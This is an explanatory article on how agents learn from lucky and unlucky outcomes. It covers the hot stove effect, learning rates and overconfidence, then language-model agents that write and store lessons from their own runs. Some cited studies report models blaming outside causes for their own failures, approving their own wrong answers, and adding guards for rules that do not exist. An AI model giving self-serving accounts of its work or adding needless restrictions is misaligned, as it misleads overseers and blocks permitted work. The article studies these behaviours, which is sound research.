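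Some newer methods ask a language model to read the finished run and imagine how it would have gone with different actions. Zhang warns that the answers show what the model expects, and that knowing the outcome isn't enough to separate luck from the effect of an action. A more reliable test is to restore the exact state before the action and run each alternative many times under the same conditions. Developers can do this for a program running in an isolated copy of a computer, but not for an email that someone has already answered.

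## When to change the policy after a bad result

After a late delivery, the agent can order from A again or switch to B. It normally sees results only from the supplier it uses, so its choice also affects what it will learn. It may leave a good supplier because of bad luck if it switches too easily, or miss a real change for the worse if it stays too long.

### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that learning from experience creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

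Suppose the agent abandons A for good at its first late delivery. The chance of five on-time deliveries in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the agent has about a 67 percent chance of leaving A within five orders. From then on it loses an average of 20 a week by ordering from B. Nothing corrects the mistake, because the agent no longer sees A's deliveries.

If the agent had no earlier record of A, its record when it leaves will also make A look worse than it is, because that record always ends with a late delivery. An agent that leaves after one order has recorded an on-time rate of 0 percent, and one that leaves after five orders has recorded 80 percent. Over many such agents, the recorded rate averages 1 − 0.25 × ln 5, or about 60 percent, although A's true rate is 80 percent. An agent that overrates a supplier discovers the error by continuing to order from it, but one that underrates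 a supplier stops ordering and so gets no new deliveries to correct its estimate.

The bias also arises when an agent tries an option less after bad results instead of dropping it entirely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average of the first two results was positive, but only once more if it was negative. If the first two results average +1, the ten new results dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the single new result dilutes them much less, and the expected final average is −2/3. Across all learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59 percent end up with a negative estimate.

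The average error is five times as large with a standard deviation of 5 as with a standard deviation of 1. A learner can therefore come to prefer steady options to variable ones that are just as good on average, even if it has no dislike of risk.

Unfamiliar options are at a disadvantage because a single result changes a short record more than one as long as A's. Suppose an agent that has always used B tries a new supplier and counts the supplier's reputation as two on-time deliveries and one late one. The agent's estimate of the new supplier's on-time rate starts at 67 percent. One late delivery lowers it to two in four, or 50 percent, and the agent goes back to B, at 60 percent, without learning whether the new supplier was better.

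Ideal statistical reasoning doesn't fully remove the effect. Denrell proved that Bayesian learners' beliefs are still right on average across learners. But if payoffs and initial beliefs follow bell curves and learners sample more after good results, most learners end up with a lower estimate than they started with, while a minority with high estimates balances them.

On a web page titled *Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell describes evidence from outside the laboratory. Dittmar and Duchin found in 2016 that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks borrowed and invested less at their new firms. This fits the hot stove effect, but those executives may also have learned something true about the dangers of debt.

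Seeing the results of options one didn't choose can reduce the bias. In an experiment by Fetchenhauer and Dunning, published in Psychological Science in 2010, people watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game with money. They underestimated how many strangers were trustworthy, but those who learned how every stranger would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted. The supplier agent could get similar feedback by asking another customer how A's deliveries are going.

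Some false impressions fade without such help. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which about 300 people each drew balls from two bags with identical contents. The researchers arranged the first 16 draws, which led people to think one bag held more balls of the common colour. People then made 84 draws from whichever bag they liked. When the common colour won points, the difference they saw between the bags shrank from 10 percentage points to 4, which was no longer significant. When the common colour was neutral and the rare one lost points, the difference shrank only from 9 to 7 and stayed significant. The effects are small, but they suggest false beliefs may last longer when people are trying to avoid losses.

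The agent can also keep testing an option it has mostly given up. Suppose a run of bad luck leads it to value a week's order from A at 50 and from B at 60. By its own estimates, ordering from A every tenth week lowers its return by an average of 1 a week. If A is really worth 80, the agent loses 20 a week for as long as it orders only from B. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also makes an agent more willing to try risky and new options, but it keeps the agent with bad options longer.

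### When a failure signals a change

Sometimes a supplier really has become worse. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that A had already broken down before the agent's latest orders, perhaps because it had lost most of its drivers, and that it now delivers on time only 10 percent of the time. If *c* is this initial chance, the probability of a breakdown after *k* late deliveries in a row is

P(breakdown | *k* late) = *c* × 0.9ᵏ / (*c* × 0.9ᵏ + (1 − *c*) × 0.2ᵏ)

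| Late deliveries in a row | Chance that A has broken down | Expected value of ordering from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 78.6 |
| 1 | 8% | 74.1 |
| 2 | 29% | 59.5 |
| 3 | 65% | 34.5 |

B is worth 60 throughout, so A is still better after one late delivery, but B is slightly better after two. The answer depends heavily on *c*. If the initial chance of a breakdown were 10 percent, one late delivery would be enough to favour B, while at 0.1 percent it would take four.

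This comparison covers only the next order. If the agent expects to keep ordering for some time, it should order from A a third time after two late deliveries. The third order is worth about 0.5 less on average than an order from B, but it is very informative. The goods have a 60 percent chance of arriving on time. If they did, the probability of a breakdown would fall to 5 percent and A's value would rise to 76.6, so the agent could return to A and gain 16.6 a week over B. Averaged over both possible results, the test improves the following week alone by about 10.

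After three late deliveries, another test is much less attractive. It loses about 25 and improves each later week by only about 2.3, so it takes about 11 weeks to make up the loss, assuming A's condition doesn't change again. An agent that wants to avoid both the hot stove effect and blind loyalty should therefore compare the loss from another test with the number of future decisions it could improve.

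### Learning rates

Many learning programs use a simpler rule to revise an estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (result − old estimate)

The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far one result moves the estimate. In a stable world, the rate should shrink as results accumulate. If the agent uses 1/*n* for the *n*th result, the estimate is the average of all results, so old ones count as much as new ones. In a changing world, old results become misleading, so the rate should stay above some minimum. A constant rate shrinks the weight of each past result by the same proportion with each new one.

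The table compares four ways to revise an estimate of 80 for supplier A. The third column gives the standard deviation of the estimate while A's true rate stays at 80 percent. The last column gives the average number of orders needed for the estimate to fall below B's 60 if A's true rate suddenly drops to 10 percent.

| Method | Estimate after one late delivery | Error due to chance | Orders needed to notice the drop |
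|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, after 100 orders | 79.2 | 4.0, and shrinking | About 40 |
| Constant rate of 0.02 | 78.4 | 4.0 | 17 |
| Constant rate of 0.1 | 72 | 9.2 | 4 |
| Constant rate of 0.3 | 56 | 16.8 | 1 |

With a rate of 0.3, the agent leaves A after a single late delivery and risks the hot stove effect. With a plain average, it could lose a great deal before it notices a breakdown. For a quantity that drifts randomly at a steady pace, the best constant rate α satisfies

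α² / (1 − α) = variance of the drift per step / variance of a single result

The results of single deliveries from A have a standard deviation of 40 points. If A's true value drifts by about 4 points a week, the right-hand side is 16/1,600, and the best learning rate is about 0.095. The agent should learn faster when the true value drifts more or the results are less noisy.

Sudden breakdowns are different, because one late delivery is probably bad luck but a run of them probably means something has changed. No constant rate can reflect this, but the Bayesian calculation does. It moves A's value by less than 5 points after the first late delivery, about 15 after the second and 25 after the third.

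### Self-serving explanations

These calculations assume that the agent judges successes and failures by the same standard. People often credit success to their own skill and blame failure on luck or other people. Mezulis and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 266 studies found that this bias is large, averaging 0.96 standard deviations.

Explaining away failures can make a poor reasoner confident. Suppose again that sound reasoning leads to on-time deliveries 80 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 60 percent, and that an agent starts out 50 percent sure its reasoning is sound. If its reasoning is unsound, it will typically have six on-time deliveries and four late ones in ten weeks. Its confidence should then fall to 26 percent. If it dismisses the late deliveries as bad luck and counts only the on-time ones, its confidence rises to 85 percent.

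Language models can show a similar bias. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans* (2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents run by the Llama 3.3 model in a two-player game. It measured how much more credit players took after a success than blame after a failure. The gap was smaller for the agents, but they also used a narrower part of the rating scale, which could make any gap look smaller.

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model explains the same failure differently depending on its role. They generated 200 records of failed tasks in which the cause was deliberately unclear. For example, a program might have timed out because of a slow server or a badly chosen setting. Each model read every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and had to blame either the agent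 or something external.

In the 100 cases where two AI agents had worked together, the six models gave different answers as the actor and as the reviewer in 26 to 39 percent of cases. Most of these changes were self-serving. Models blamed outside causes as the actor but the agent as the reviewer in 23 to 31 percent of cases, and did the reverse in 3 to 10 percent. When the agent had worked with a human user, GPT-5.1 changed its answer in 6 percent of cases. It blamed the agent in both roles in the other 94 percent, so its consistency doesn't show that it had found the true causes.

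Li and colleagues kept the record identical and changed only the role, so their comparison avoids a mistake that can make agents look self-serving. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) studied chains of agents that passed work between companies. In chains of three companies, GPT agents traced a fault correctly 13 percent of the time when it began in their own company and 44 percent when it began elsewhere. The difference came from the agents' positions in the chain, because an agent where the fault entered saw it arrive with incoming material and naturally blamed someone earlier. When the researchers compared agents at the same distance from the fault, the apparent self-excusing disappeared.

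Li and colleagues report that telling a model to be objective often produces more excuses. They trained a small model to write the explanation that its role suggests, test it against the evidence and reach a conclusion. The training data came from tasks where the cause of failure was known. Either the system had not supplied information the agent needed, or the agent had the information and reasoned badly. On financial questions, the trained model identified the cause 71 percent of the time, compared with 43 to 55 percent for larger models prompted to take both roles. It made self-serving changes 5 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 25 percent for the larger models.

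### How overconfidence can misdirect learning

An agent that overrates its own skill can reason correctly from every result and still move away from the best action. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, describe an overconfident team member who is disappointed by the team's performance and concludes that his teammates are less able than they really are. He takes more control, which makes performance worse, and then blames his teammates for that too.

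Their simplest model can illustrate this with numbers. Suppose a manager's skill contributes 50 to a team's output, but the manager is certain that it contributes 60. The rest of the team has an ability of 70, which is also the best amount of work to delegate. Each unit of work above or below that amount costs half a unit of output:

output = manager's skill + team's ability − 0.5 × |work delegated − team's ability|

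The manager starts with the correct estimate of the team, delegates 70 and expects 60 + 70 = 130. The actual output is 120. The manager refuses to doubt their own skill, so they conclude that the team is worse than they thought. A team ability of 63.3 would explain the result, because the manager would then have delegated 6.7 too much, which would reduce output by 3.3 and give 60 + 63.3 − 3.3 = 120. The manager therefore delegates less next time. In the table, for simplicity, there is no random noise and the manager revises the estimate from the latest result alone.

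| Round | Manager's estimate of the team, and work delegated | Expected output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 130 | 120 |
| 2 | 63.3 | 123.3 | 116.7 |
| 3 | 58.9 | 118.9 | 114.4 |
| Long run | 50 | 110 | 110 |

In the long run, the manager's forecasts are accurate, so the results don't prompt the manager to reconsider. Yet the team produces 10 less than if the manager had learned nothing and kept delegating 70.

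If *k* is the cost of each misjudged unit (0.5 here), the final error in the estimate of the team is

overconfidence / (1 − *k*)

Here that is 10/0.5 = 20. If the loss per misjudged unit were 0.8, the manager would end up 50 away from the truth and lose 40. Heidhues and colleagues point out that this is perverse, because the manager strays furthest when mistakes are most harmful.

Underconfidence does much less harm. A manager who puts their own skill at 40 gets better results than expected at first, and so overrates the team. The manager then delegates too much, which lowers output and corrects part of the error. With *k* at 0.5, the manager's estimate ends up only 10/1.5 = 6.7 away from the truth, and the loss is 3.3.

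Overconfidence can also be harmless if the best action depends only on the combined ability of the manager and the team. The manager may divide the credit wrongly but still learn the correct total and act on it. Overconfidence can do harm when the two abilities call for different actions, as in delegation. Heidhues and colleagues show that an overconfident agent may also switch tasks too readily, because it blames its circumstances for bad results that come from its own limited skill. The supplier agent would make this mistake if its own late orders caused delays but it overrated its punctuality and kept changing suppliers.

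Experiments support the theory. In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals* (2020), participants had to learn how accurately a marker graded answers. Over time, overconfident participants put in less effort and their beliefs about the marker became less accurate. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* also found that overconfident people's beliefs became increasingly mistaken, and that letting them experiment and gather new information sometimes made this worse. More results from the same task won't solve the problem if the agent keeps overestimating its skill when it interprets them. It needs a separate measure of its skill, such as scores for its past decisions or results from work it did alone.

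### How language models update in repeated choice

In experiments, language models have both overreacted to the latest result and reacted too little to losses. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 110 people. In each task, the models chose between two options 100 times and were shown after each choice what both options had paid.

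In one task, the safe option always paid 0. The risky option paid 1 in 90 percent of rounds and −10 in the rest, for an average of −0.1. People chose the risky option 71 percent of the time, and the models chose it 74 to 90 percent of the time. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. People were most willing to take the risk three rounds after a loss and then gradually became more cautious, perhaps because they were looking for patterns in the payoffs.

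Across all four tasks, the models picked the option that had paid more in the previous round 78 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for people. The models did this even when each prompt listed every past result, so they could easily have compared the averages. They behaved much like an agent with a learning rate close to 1.

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found something closer to the opposite in newer models. Each model chose between two imaginary planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 coins each time. The better planet usually had an 80 percent chance of a win and the other 20 percent, but the odds changed during the game. The models saw only the result of the planet they chose. After a win, they chose the same planet again more than 93 percent of the time. The table shows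 how the models responded to losses and to changes in the odds when the new odds were unpredictable, along with figures from a human comparison group.

| | Switched after a loss | Choices before leaving the former best planet | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27 | 118 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 21% | 10 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 11 | 131 |
| People | 50% | 3 | 137 |

Gemini-3 won almost as often as people did but took much longer to abandon an option that had become worse, a weakness its win total alone would not have shown. Wang and colleagues also fitted separate learning rates for wins and losses. When the odds changed in a fixed order, DeepSeek-V3.2's rates were 0.42 for wins and 0.03 for losses, so it learned almost nothing from losses. Gemini-3's rates were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Wang and colleagues caution that these rates summarise behaviour and may not match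 any process inside the model.

Differences between the experiments may explain part of the contrast. Wang and colleagues told the models in the prompt that the odds might change and that even the better planet would sometimes lose, which is a good reason to ignore a single loss. Models also differ. In *CogJev* (2026), three models chose the new best option 83 to 91 percent of the time 15 to 19 trials after a reversal, four others did so 43 to 55 percent of the time, and one chose the same option in all 800 trials.

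Slow learning matters less when the odds stay the same. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found average learning rates of 0.17 to 0.33 in stable tasks where one option was better, and 0.09 to 0.22 where both were equal. According to *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models from three companies outperformed people on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn which decks of cards pay best in the long run.

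Reinforcement learning can improve a model's timing. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In one kind of game, a key opens a chest 80 percent of the time unless the lock has changed. The lock has changed in 5 percent of cases, and then only a hammer works. Calculated in the same way as for supplier A, the chance that the lock has changed is 21 percent after the key fails once and 57 percent after it fails twice. The best policy is to switch to the hammer after the second failure.

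The scripted player in the training games switched tools with a probability equal to its belief that the lock had changed, and the models learned to do the same. Their probability of switching from the key to the hammer was 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning made them less likely to switch after one failure, at 10 percent, and more likely to switch after two, at 77 percent, even though the key had earned most of the rewards.

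This worked only if the models already tried the hammer often enough. When the training games showed the switch in at most 1 of every 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning even reduced the small probability that the models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half, because they kept earning rewards with the key. With four to eight times as much reinforcement learning at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. Like an agent that has stopped ordering from A, the models couldn't discover the value of an action they almost never took.

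## Language-model agents that write lessons from their own runs

Many language-model agents learn without any change to the model itself. After a run, a model reviews the agent's decisions using a record of what happened and writes a short lesson, which the agent reads at the start of later runs. If the lesson is based on a chance result, it can lead to worse decisions later. After one late delivery from A, the supplier agent might write "If A fails, switch to B", then read the note a week later and order from B, the worse supplier.

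### Reflexion and ReasoningBank

The pattern goes back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), in which one model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model turns the score and the record of the attempt into written advice. The agent then retries the task with its last one to three pieces of advice in its prompt. It eventually completed 130 of 134 text-based household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, written reflections raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the agent its previous attempt did.

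Shinn and colleagues note that to write useful advice, the agent has to find where its attempt went wrong, which is the credit assignment problem again. A wrong guess about this does limited damage in Reflexion because the agent retries the same task at once and soon drops old advice.

Newer systems keep lessons for longer and apply them to other tasks. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. Before a new task, the agent retrieves lessons from the most similar past tasks. Afterwards, a model judges whether the run succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The program then uses a second prompt to generate new lessons, with different instructions for successes and failures. It adds these lessons to the store and never removes any.

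With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, this memory raised the success rate on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, from 40.5 to 48.8 percent. Lessons from failures contributed to the gain. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0 percent of the time without memory, 46.5 percent with lessons from successes only, and 49.7 percent with lessons from both successes and failures. A designer who discarded all lessons from failures to avoid learning from bad luck would therefore lose some useful ones.

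The judge was right about only 72.7 percent of the shopping runs. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found similar results between 70 and 90 percent. But even a perfect judge would only determine whether a run succeeded, not whether the agent chose well. If the supplier agent always orders from A, about ten deliveries a year will be late, and every lesson it writes from those failures will be about a sound choice.

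### An experiment with assigned outcomes

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how strongly chance outcomes influence an agent's next decision through the lessons it writes. Each of the 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales data or sending invoices, offered two tools that cost the same and differed only in reliability. A log covered the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool, with success rates of 80 to 93 percent for the better one and 50 to 70 percent for the worse. The gap was always too wide for one more result to reverse the ranking.

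For each task, Nakayashiki scripted four previous runs. In each, the agent had used either the better or the worse tool and had either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. Because the script fixed the outcomes, they gave no information about whether the agent had chosen the better tool. Each of 11 models then wrote lessons from these runs using ReasoningBank's published instructions, with two small changes to fit the tasks.

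A fresh session of the same model, called the reader, then chose a tool for the next run. It received the full log, the result of the previous run and one saved note. The note was a lesson from that run, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite outcome, or an irrelevant fact. Other readers received lessons written under revised instructions, or only an order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the plan before the main experiment, which produced 90,084 usable answers. The table gives the percentage of readers that chose the worse tool, averaged over the models.

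| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool, succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

To isolate the lesson's effect, Nakayashiki subtracted the change that the failure caused in readers with an irrelevant note from the change it caused in readers with a lesson:

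(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6. The same calculation for lucky successes of the worse tool gives 0.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The reader already had the log and the previous result, so the lesson gave it no new facts about the tools. A reader that gives the lesson extra weight in effect counts one failure twice. If the supplier agent switched to B in 11.6 percent of the weeks after a late delivery, its loss would average 0.116 × 20 = 2.3 across all such weeks. This estimate covers one lesson read once, and Nakayashiki did not test what happens as lessons accumulate.

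Half of the logs stated that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points for those tasks and 18.1 points for the rest, but the tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that adding the statement reduces the effect. Without the statement, a reader could reasonably wonder whether a failure meant the tool had broken, so not every switch was a clear mistake. However, readers given an irrelevant note had the same reason to worry and almost never switched.

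### How the models differed

When the better tool failed by chance, three models never switched to the worse one, but Qwen 3.8 Max switched in 39 percent of cases. The table shows how often each model switched under ReasoningBank's instructions and two revised versions of them.

| Model | ReasoningBank's instructions | With a note about judging the decision | One neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
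| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

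Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they write lessons or how they read them. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. That can be good advice within a run, but Qwen applied it to the first choice of the next run and picked the worse tool.

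A lesson can do harm without naming the worse tool. Grok 4.7 never named that tool in its lessons about these failures, but in one it called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check". Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67 percent of its lessons and never chose it afterwards. A filter that searched lessons for the names of bad tools would therefore block many harmless lessons and miss some harmful ones.

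### Why the failure instruction may cause the harm

For failed runs, ReasoningBank instructs the model that writes the lessons to think about "why the trajectory failed" and suggest ways to prevent the failure. The published code also includes a request for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". This wording implies that the agent did something wrong. If the choice was sound and the error temporary, the right answer is that the agent should do the same again, but the instructions make that answer hard to give.

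After a lucky success, the writer gets a different instruction, and the log still shows that the tool is unreliable. This could explain why bad luck had so much more effect than good luck. However, the scripts also differed in that the agent gave its reason only when it picked the better tool.

The lesson also had an effect only when the reader learned of a failure. When the reader learned that the better tool had just succeeded, it chose the worse tool only 0.2 percent of the time after seeing the same lesson. No reader saw a lesson without the previous result, and none saw a note that repeated the failure without giving advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether the advice caused the harm or whether reading about the failure twice was enough.

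Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions. The first was a note asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome. It also stated that one result alone cannot show whether a choice was good or bad, and ended with "Recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound". This note directly applies the standard for decision quality, and it lowered the average rate from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. It clearly helped three of the six models with the largest effects.

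The second change replaced the separate instructions with one neutral version for successes and failures, which also invited the writer to say so if no change was needed. The rate fell to 3.1 percent, and five of the six models clearly improved. Mistral Large 4 was the exception, as it was under the first change. Because the neutral version both removes the assumption of fault and lets the writer recommend no change, the result doesn't show which of these helped.

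Both changes might also suppress warnings that the agent needs. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so a writer that always recommended no change would have done perfectly. If A had lost most of its drivers, the same writer might dismiss each late delivery as bad luck. A writer that sees one run at a time would struggle to notice such a change, because the evidence is spread across several failures.

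### Repairs for failures that never happened

Another experiment supports the idea that instructions that assume faults can lead a model to find faults that aren't there. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to improve the software around an agent that played a simple board game. Each model read a log of games and chose which guards, or automatic checks, to switch on. One guard blocked violations of a "special rule" that the game didn't have. The instructions described the logs as "failing games", even when every move was legal.

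When legal games had no unusual features, the models switched on the special-rule guard in none of 60 runs. When some games happened to include repeated moves to the same square, the models switched it on in 15 of 60 runs, often describing the repetition as a likely violation. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of those 15 runs. The models seem to have borrowed a rule from familiar board games, since chess has a rule about repeated positions. Patterns that don't resemble such a rule, such as moves along one diagonal, led to no false alarms in 180 runs.

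Replacing the reference to failures with neutral wording reduced the false alarms to 0 in 60, as did adding a sentence stating that the list of rules was complete. When the log contained real illegal moves that were marked as illegal, the original instructions led to the right guard in all 60 runs.

Wang and colleagues then let the models make changes over four rounds, with neutral wording and a rule that accepted any guard that did not lower the score. The models had added the unnecessary guard to 1 of 60 systems after the first round and to 11 after the fourth, although they could see that their score was already perfect. The guard stayed in those systems because the program never removed guards. A stricter rule accepted a guard only if the model cited a confirmed failure that the guard would prevent. Under this rule, none of the 60 systems gained the unnecessary guard, and all gained the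 guards they needed in games with real errors.

So a neutral instruction does not necessarily stop an agent from responding to real faults. But those errors were clearly marked, and a supplier's gradual decline would be harder to recognise.

### Unstable gains and lucky shortcuts

An agent's early luck can affect what it learns later. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank and an older method three times each on three sets of web tasks, using GPT-5-mini. They gave the lesson writer the true result of each task, so errors in judging success could not affect the lessons. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the success rate still varied more between runs with memory than without it. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

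On WebArena, ReasoningBank's average gain was 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The benchmark's usual order starts with easier tasks. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 points worse than without memory. More detailed feedback and clearer instructions for the lesson writer recovered less than a third of that loss. A single run in the usual order could therefore make a harmful memory look useful.

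They also found that the agent reused a shortcut after it succeeded by luck. When a map website was slow to load, the agent sometimes estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe and ignores roads. This occasionally gave an acceptable answer, and the agent then saved the shortcut as a strategy. The earlier it did so, the more often it used the shortcut in later tasks.

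This seems to conflict with Nakayashiki's finding that lucky successes did almost no harm. One likely reason is that his readers had a long log of the worse tool's failures, whereas the web agent had no record of how often its shortcut gave a wrong answer. If so, a reliable count of past results may do more to keep an agent from being misled by good luck than by bad luck.

### Agents that overrate their own memories

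Some agents also store a score with each past attempt and trust high-scoring ones more. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade themselves without seeing the correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31 percent of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41 percent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 percent. (The grading methods differed slightly, so these figures don't rank the models.)

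Such mistakes can feed on themselves. Let *p* be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on a new task is then

*e* = *e*₀ + κ*p*

where *e*₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ measures how much bad memories mislead it. If it approves a share *l* of its wrong answers and a share *s* of its right ones, the wrong share of the memories it adds is

*el* / (*el* + (1 − *e*)*s*)

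The share of trusted memories that are wrong stops changing when this equals *p*. For an agent that wrote database queries, Asadolahi and colleagues measured *e*₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, *l* = 0.76 and *s* = 0.90. If bad memories had no effect on new answers, 28 percent of trusted memories would be wrong. Putting 28 percent back into the formula as *p* gives 39 percent, repeating the step gives 43, and the figure eventually levels off at 45. The actual share was 42 percent.

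A stronger judge may make the same mistakes as the agent. When GPT-5.4 regraded answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation between the stored scores and the truth rose only from 0.22 to 0.32. Checking the answers against retrieved documents raised it to 0.81. The documents helped because they were a separate source of evidence whose errors had little to do with the agent's own.

Even crude checks can help if they are independent. For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the score of a memory if its query crashed, returned nothing useful or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. Over 1,534 questions, the agent was right 52.4 percent of the time without memory, 54.0 percent with self-graded memory and 56.9 percent with these checks. The checks missed many errors, but 90 percent of the memories they flagged were wrong. Lowering a score is worthwhile on average if

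share of flagged memories that are wrong > loss / (gain + loss)

where the gain comes from distrusting a bad memory and the loss from distrusting a good one. If the loss is three times the gain, at least 75 percent of the flags must be right.

### Changes adopted after a lucky run

An agent can also rewrite its standing instructions and tools, together called its harness. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, used one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol to control a simulated robot arm and another to improve the harness. In each round, the second copy read the records of a batch of attempts and proposed one change to the harness.

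With every change accepted, the robot's success rate rose from 42 to 47 percent in five rounds of 100 attempts each, then fell to 34 percent by the eighth. Later changes built on earlier ones that had looked good only by chance. Wei and colleagues then kept a change only if it beat the current version on the same 100 cases. Of 30 proposed changes, 22 failed this test. The final version succeeded in 67 percent of attempts at new tasks, compared with 51 percent for the original.

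The rule worked much worse with small batches. After 30 rounds, the success rate on new tasks was 47 percent with batches of 5, 54 percent with 10 and 51 percent with 20. The version developed on 10 cases had succeeded in 7 of them, but that success rate didn't carry over to other tasks.

Larger batches make it less likely that a harmful change will look like an improvement. Suppose a change lowers the true success rate from 41 to 31 percent. If the results are independent, the worse version still has about a 25 percent chance of beating the old one over 5 attempts each, but only about a 6 percent chance over 100 attempts each. The supplier agent takes an even greater risk if it rewrites its ordering policy after a single delivery.

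### What to store

An agent's memory should keep facts separate from advice. Ye and colleagues describe unchecked memories as "unverified hypotheses", and Asadolahi and colleagues recommend deciding separately whether to write a memory and whether to trust it. After the late delivery, the supplier agent could store the following.

| What to store | Example |
|---|---|
| Results as running counts | A: 80 on time in 101. B: 60 in 100. |
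| The choice and the reasons for it | Ordered from A, at 80 percent against 60. |
| A verdict on the choice | Sound on what the agent knew. No change needed. |
| The source of the result | The warehouse's arrival time, not the agent's own opinion. |
| Any lesson, with its conditions and the evidence for it | After two late deliveries in a row, ask A what has changed. Not yet tested. |

The counts let a later reader check advice against the whole record and notice a series of failures they couldn't see from any single lesson. Stating the conditions should make it harder to mistake a step meant for recovering within one run for a rule about the next run. The agent should be able to delete a lesson that never proves useful.

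If a task can be repeated, the agent can also wait for more than one result before writing a lesson. Ouyang and colleagues had the agent attempt each web task five times and compare the attempts to find what the successful ones had in common. This raised the success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.8 to 51.8 percent. Repeated attempts take more compute, and they aren't possible for an order that the agent can place only once.

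### How to test a memory system

A designer can test a memory system before using it by assigning outcomes, as Nakayashiki did. The designer prepares tasks with a known best choice, scripts good and bad decisions, and pairs each decision once with a success and once with a failure. The system then writes its lessons, and the agent chooses again in fresh sessions, given a lesson, an irrelevant note or a plain statement of the previous result. The original experiment did not include the plain statement, which would help to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of restating the result.

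The test also needs failures that call for a change, such as an error message for a tool that has been permanently shut down. A good system should keep using the better tool after a temporary error and stop using it after a permanent one. If the test included only temporary errors, a system that never learned anything would get a perfect score.

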